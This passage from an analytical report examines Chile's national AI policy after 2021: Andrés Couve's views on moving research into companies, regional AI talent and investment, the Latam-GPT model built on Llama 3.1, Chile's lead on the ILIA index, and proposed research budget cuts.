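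The lower house then approved the bill only in part, because some provisions failed in separate votes. According to the Ministerio de Ciencia, the bill had reached the Senate's committee on future challenges by the 2026 handover, but the committee had not begun to debate it.

Nothing connects Couve to this bill, and the 2021 policy came with no AI law. The legal measure Couve mentioned at the launch, a stronger data protection law, was enacted in 2024. That law is relevant to the bill because the lack of a data protection agency left doubts in 2023 about who would enforce any rules on AI.

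## What has the region built since 2022, and what obstacles does Couve see?

Couve has kept speaking about science policy since leaving office in March 2022, but apparently very little about AI. His fullest later statement is *Andrés Couve*, an interview in the Chilean design journal Base that appeared online in 2025. It covers science and innovation in general and does not mention AI. The publisher describes his book *La liebre y el compás* (2024), also without mentioning AI, as an essay on why people do science, why superstition survives the evidence against it, and what part freedom and intuition play in understanding.

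The interview is still relevant to AI, because it describes an obstacle that any plan to produce the technology in Chile would meet.

### Research that companies do not use

Couve thinks Chile is fairly good at producing scientific knowledge, which the state has funded steadily for years, but he sees problems in the stages that follow. He said programmes to place people with doctorates in companies have not succeeded because researchers, whom he compared to aliens on Earth, bring a pace, a language and methods that have nothing to do with business.

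Couve contrasted scientists with designers. A scientist who submits an unfinished manuscript to a journal may permanently lose the editors' trust, while a designer lets people try a rough version and then improves it. Companies already work with designers fairly routinely, so Couve would use design to bring science into business.

Couve would also start from a problem that somebody needs to solve. He thinks the pandemic data work succeeded because everyone involved wanted to save lives. When the emergency ended, the researchers published papers and the telephone company found new lines of business. Couve admitted that such a common purpose is very hard to create in normal times.

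Couve has a stake in this remedy, because Idemax, the consultancy he joined, sells strategic design. In the Base interview, he called design his own bet and the firm's. He named no company where design had made a researcher's placement work. A simpler explanation for the failed placements is that many Chilean companies can buy the technology they need abroad and have little use for a researcher, which better communication would not change.

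Couve wants universities to reward academics when a company or public body uses their work, not only when they publish. He also wants science students to learn how business and politics work. He recalled that when he returned to Chile in 2004, its research universities were not very different from those of rich countries, but now "we are falling behind".

Couve described a larger role for the state in a podcast that The Clinic's *Andrés Couve* (2026) reported on in June. He said a country has to fund research, coordinate it, and give it strategic direction at the highest political level. He had said something similar in 2021 about the ministry steering development. In the podcast, he was defending the ministry's existence a month after President José Antonio Kast had questioned spending on university research that ended in a beautiful book and created no jobs. Couve answered that research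 creates jobs and also has other values that a democratic society needs.

### What this would mean for AI

Couve has not applied the argument to AI. If he is right and the argument extends to AI, Chile could pay for hundreds of doctorates in the field and still build few AI systems. The same objection applies to the 2021 Action Plan, which Couve presented, because its proposals also included placing people with doctorates in technology companies, a method he later judged a failure.

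The clash of cultures may be milder in AI than in Couve's own field. AI researchers often release a rough version of a system and then improve it, much as designers do, and they use many of the same tools as software companies. A machine-learning graduate would probably be less out of place in a Santiago bank than a cell biologist would.

But AI graduates are also easier to lose, because foreign companies want them. Couve spoke of researchers who stay in the university, not of those who leave the country. *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) reported that the region had fallen further below the world average in AI talent since 2022 and that its loss of talent was accelerating. Incentives for academics would do little to change that unless Chilean employers also offered attractive work.

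Couve also said Chile's base of knowledge was neither rich nor diverse, so the country could solve only fairly simple problems. This is hard to reconcile with his praise for the research system. For AI, it would mean that Chile needs more research as well as better use of the research it has.

### More researchers, little investment

The region has made most progress in training and research. Advances since 2021 include CENIA and the first AI doctorate in Chile and Latin America, according to Semanario Local. CENIA does research, transfers technology to users and works with the wider public, according to its director, Álvaro Soto, in TVN's *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA*. The transfer work addresses the gap that Couve described.

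Other countries have followed or caught up. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that all 20 countries in the newest edition of the index have master's programmes in AI, 14 have doctoral programmes, and 65% have at least one specialised research centre, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Pablo Barceló, a principal investigator at CENIA, said the region was much more mature than four years earlier but still had important gaps. These figures count programmes and centres but don't measure their size.

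Investment is much weaker. According to Soto and colleagues, Latin America and the Caribbean produce 6.6% of the world's GDP but receive 1.12% of its investment in AI. They also put the region's share of the global market for AI applications at 15–20%, which is more plausible as a share of downloads than of revenue. Even if the true figure is half that, the region's share of AI use is far larger than its share of investment. The 2021 policy was meant to move Chile out of this position.

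Companies lag behind individuals in using AI. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reported Microsoft's estimate that 24% of Chile's working-age population used AI in the second quarter of 2026, closer to the 28.8% in the richer Global North than to the 16.2% in the Global South. Only 6.8% of small companies in the region use it, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026). This fits Couve's view that the difficulty is getting knowledge into businesses, though small companies may simply lack the money or a good reason to use AI.

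### Latam-GPT

The region's best-known AI system is Latam-GPT, a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own). CENIA leads the project and presented it in Santiago on 10 February 2026, with President Gabriel Boric attending. Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) counted Chile and 15 other countries as participants. By October, TeleSemana was reporting about 60 participating institutions from 15 countries.

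The developers based Latam-GPT on Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta had released in July 2024 for others to adapt. They apparently trained it further on text from the region instead of building a model from scratch. That saves a great deal of money, but much of Latam-GPT's ability therefore comes from a foreign model that was already old when CENIA presented the project.

Reports differ on how much text the developers used. TeleSemana gives a figure of more than 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Spanish and Portuguese. Latin America Reports had earlier, in February, given 70 billion words, or perhaps 100 billion tokens. The collection may have grown between the two reports, or the earlier one may have confused words with parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, since one version of Llama 3.1 has 70 billion parameters.

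Latam-GPT's backers justify the project by saying that Spanish makes up only about 4% of the data used to train large models, and Portuguese about 2%. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and 6% of that would be 900 billion, three times the size of Latam-GPT's own collection. The amount of text in these languages is therefore a poor argument for a regional model. A better one is that local institutions hold court rulings, school texts and archives that foreign companies have never collected.

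The argument is even stronger for indigenous languages, which have far less text to learn from. CENIA plans to begin with Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people, and Rapa Nui, spoken on Easter Island.

The project is still short of money. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to give Latam-GPT 250,000 dollars in credits for Azure, the cloud computing service it already runs on. The credits are not cash, and they last until February 2027. If an hour on one advanced chip costs three dollars, they would buy roughly 83,000 hours, a little over 1% of the seven million hours that Meta reported using to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They can help CENIA run and adapt a model, but not build one comparable to that Llama model from scratch.

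It is also unclear how open the model will be. *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026), published on a European Commission website, described it as open source and as a way to combat linguistic bias. But TeleSemana pointed out that the agreement with Microsoft does not settle the terms on which others may obtain, change or reuse the model. A university needs to know those terms before building a tutoring system on Latam-GPT.

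Neither Latin America Reports nor TeleSemana gave any test scores for Latam-GPT. The most useful test would compare it with the best foreign models on the same questions about Latin American law, history and everyday speech. If the foreign models did better even on those questions, Latam-GPT's main value would be what its developers had learned.

Soto says the project already lets the region join the AI revolution "as an active participant" that develops its own technology. Boric stressed the skills and the networks between institutions that it would build. Both claims are reasonable, since dozens of institutions have pooled data and worked on one model, and the people involved have learned more about how such systems work than they could have by buying one.

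Latin America Reports called Latam-GPT a significant step but wrote that the region still trailed the United States, China and Europe in models, infrastructure or investment. Rodrigo Durán, the head of CENIA, did not present it as a rival to other models. Bove (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, reported his reasons, along with an account of why existing systems make more mistakes about Latin America.

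Latam-GPT is good evidence that the region can adapt a large model, which is enough to call the participants producers of AI in a modest sense. But they depended on American companies for both the base model and the cloud service, so the project is weak evidence that the region could make a large model without foreign help.

### Chile's rank and the goal for 2031

The policy's two goals for 2031 are to lead the region and to pass the OECD average. Chile has already reached the first, at least on ILIA. It ranked first for the fourth year running in the 2026 edition, with 71.4 points to Brazil's 68.4 and Uruguay's 67 (Corvalán, 2026, *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*). Mexico, which has a far larger economy, scored only 52 (Acento, *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial*).

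The policy may deserve little of the credit. ILIA began in 2023 and Chile led from the start, so the index cannot show where the country would have stood without a policy. CENIA, which compiles the index, is also a Chilean centre that receives state money. ECLAC's involvement offers some protection against bias, but an outside ranking would be more convincing.

ILIA covers AI research, development and adoption, but also governance and enabling factors such as infrastructure and talent, so a country can rank high without building many systems. The difference is clearest in computing power, where Brazil has 92% of the region's capacity and the other 19 countries, including Chile, share the remaining 8%. TeleSemana describes Germany's capacity as 29 times larger than Brazil's.

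The OECD goal looks distant. The 2026 edition of the index compared Latin America with Singapore and four OECD members (Germany, Spain, Portugal and Estonia). Corvalán wrote that the comparison revealed large gaps in infrastructure, research and adoption. In Cooperativa's *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen* (2026), Antonia Moreno, who manages the index at CENIA, pointed to another gap in education, where Chile is well behind Singapore.

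Chile may soon have less money to close these gaps. El Español reported that only Brazil and Colombia have a budget to carry out their national AI strategies. In October 2026 Sergio Lavandero, president of Chile's Academy of Sciences, told a congressional subcommittee that the government's proposed budget would reduce research investment from 0.41% to 0.31% of GDP. El Mostrador's *Presidente de Academia de Ciencias y recortes* (2026) compares these figures with an OECD average of 1% for state investment alone. A cut of about a quarter would also undermine Couve's premise in the Base interview that Chile at least funds the production of knowledge steadily.

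The government still says it wants Chile to do more than consume AI. In August, science minister Ximena Lincolao said Chileans must also "crear con ella" (create with it), according to Arriaza (2026) in *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030*. That is an easier goal than creating AI, because a Santiago company could meet it by building an app on an imported American model.

In November the ministry signed a memorandum of understanding on AI with the American company OpenAI. Lincolao defended it by rejecting what she called a false choice between innovation on one side and safety and basic rights on the other, according to Cooperativa's *Gobierno volvió a defender el acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026). Former minister Aisén Etcheverry objected to the nature of the company and to Chile's lack of a technology strategy to guide the partnership, but not to working with private companies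 in general, according to Cooperativa's *Exministra Etcheverry cuestionó acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI* (2026).
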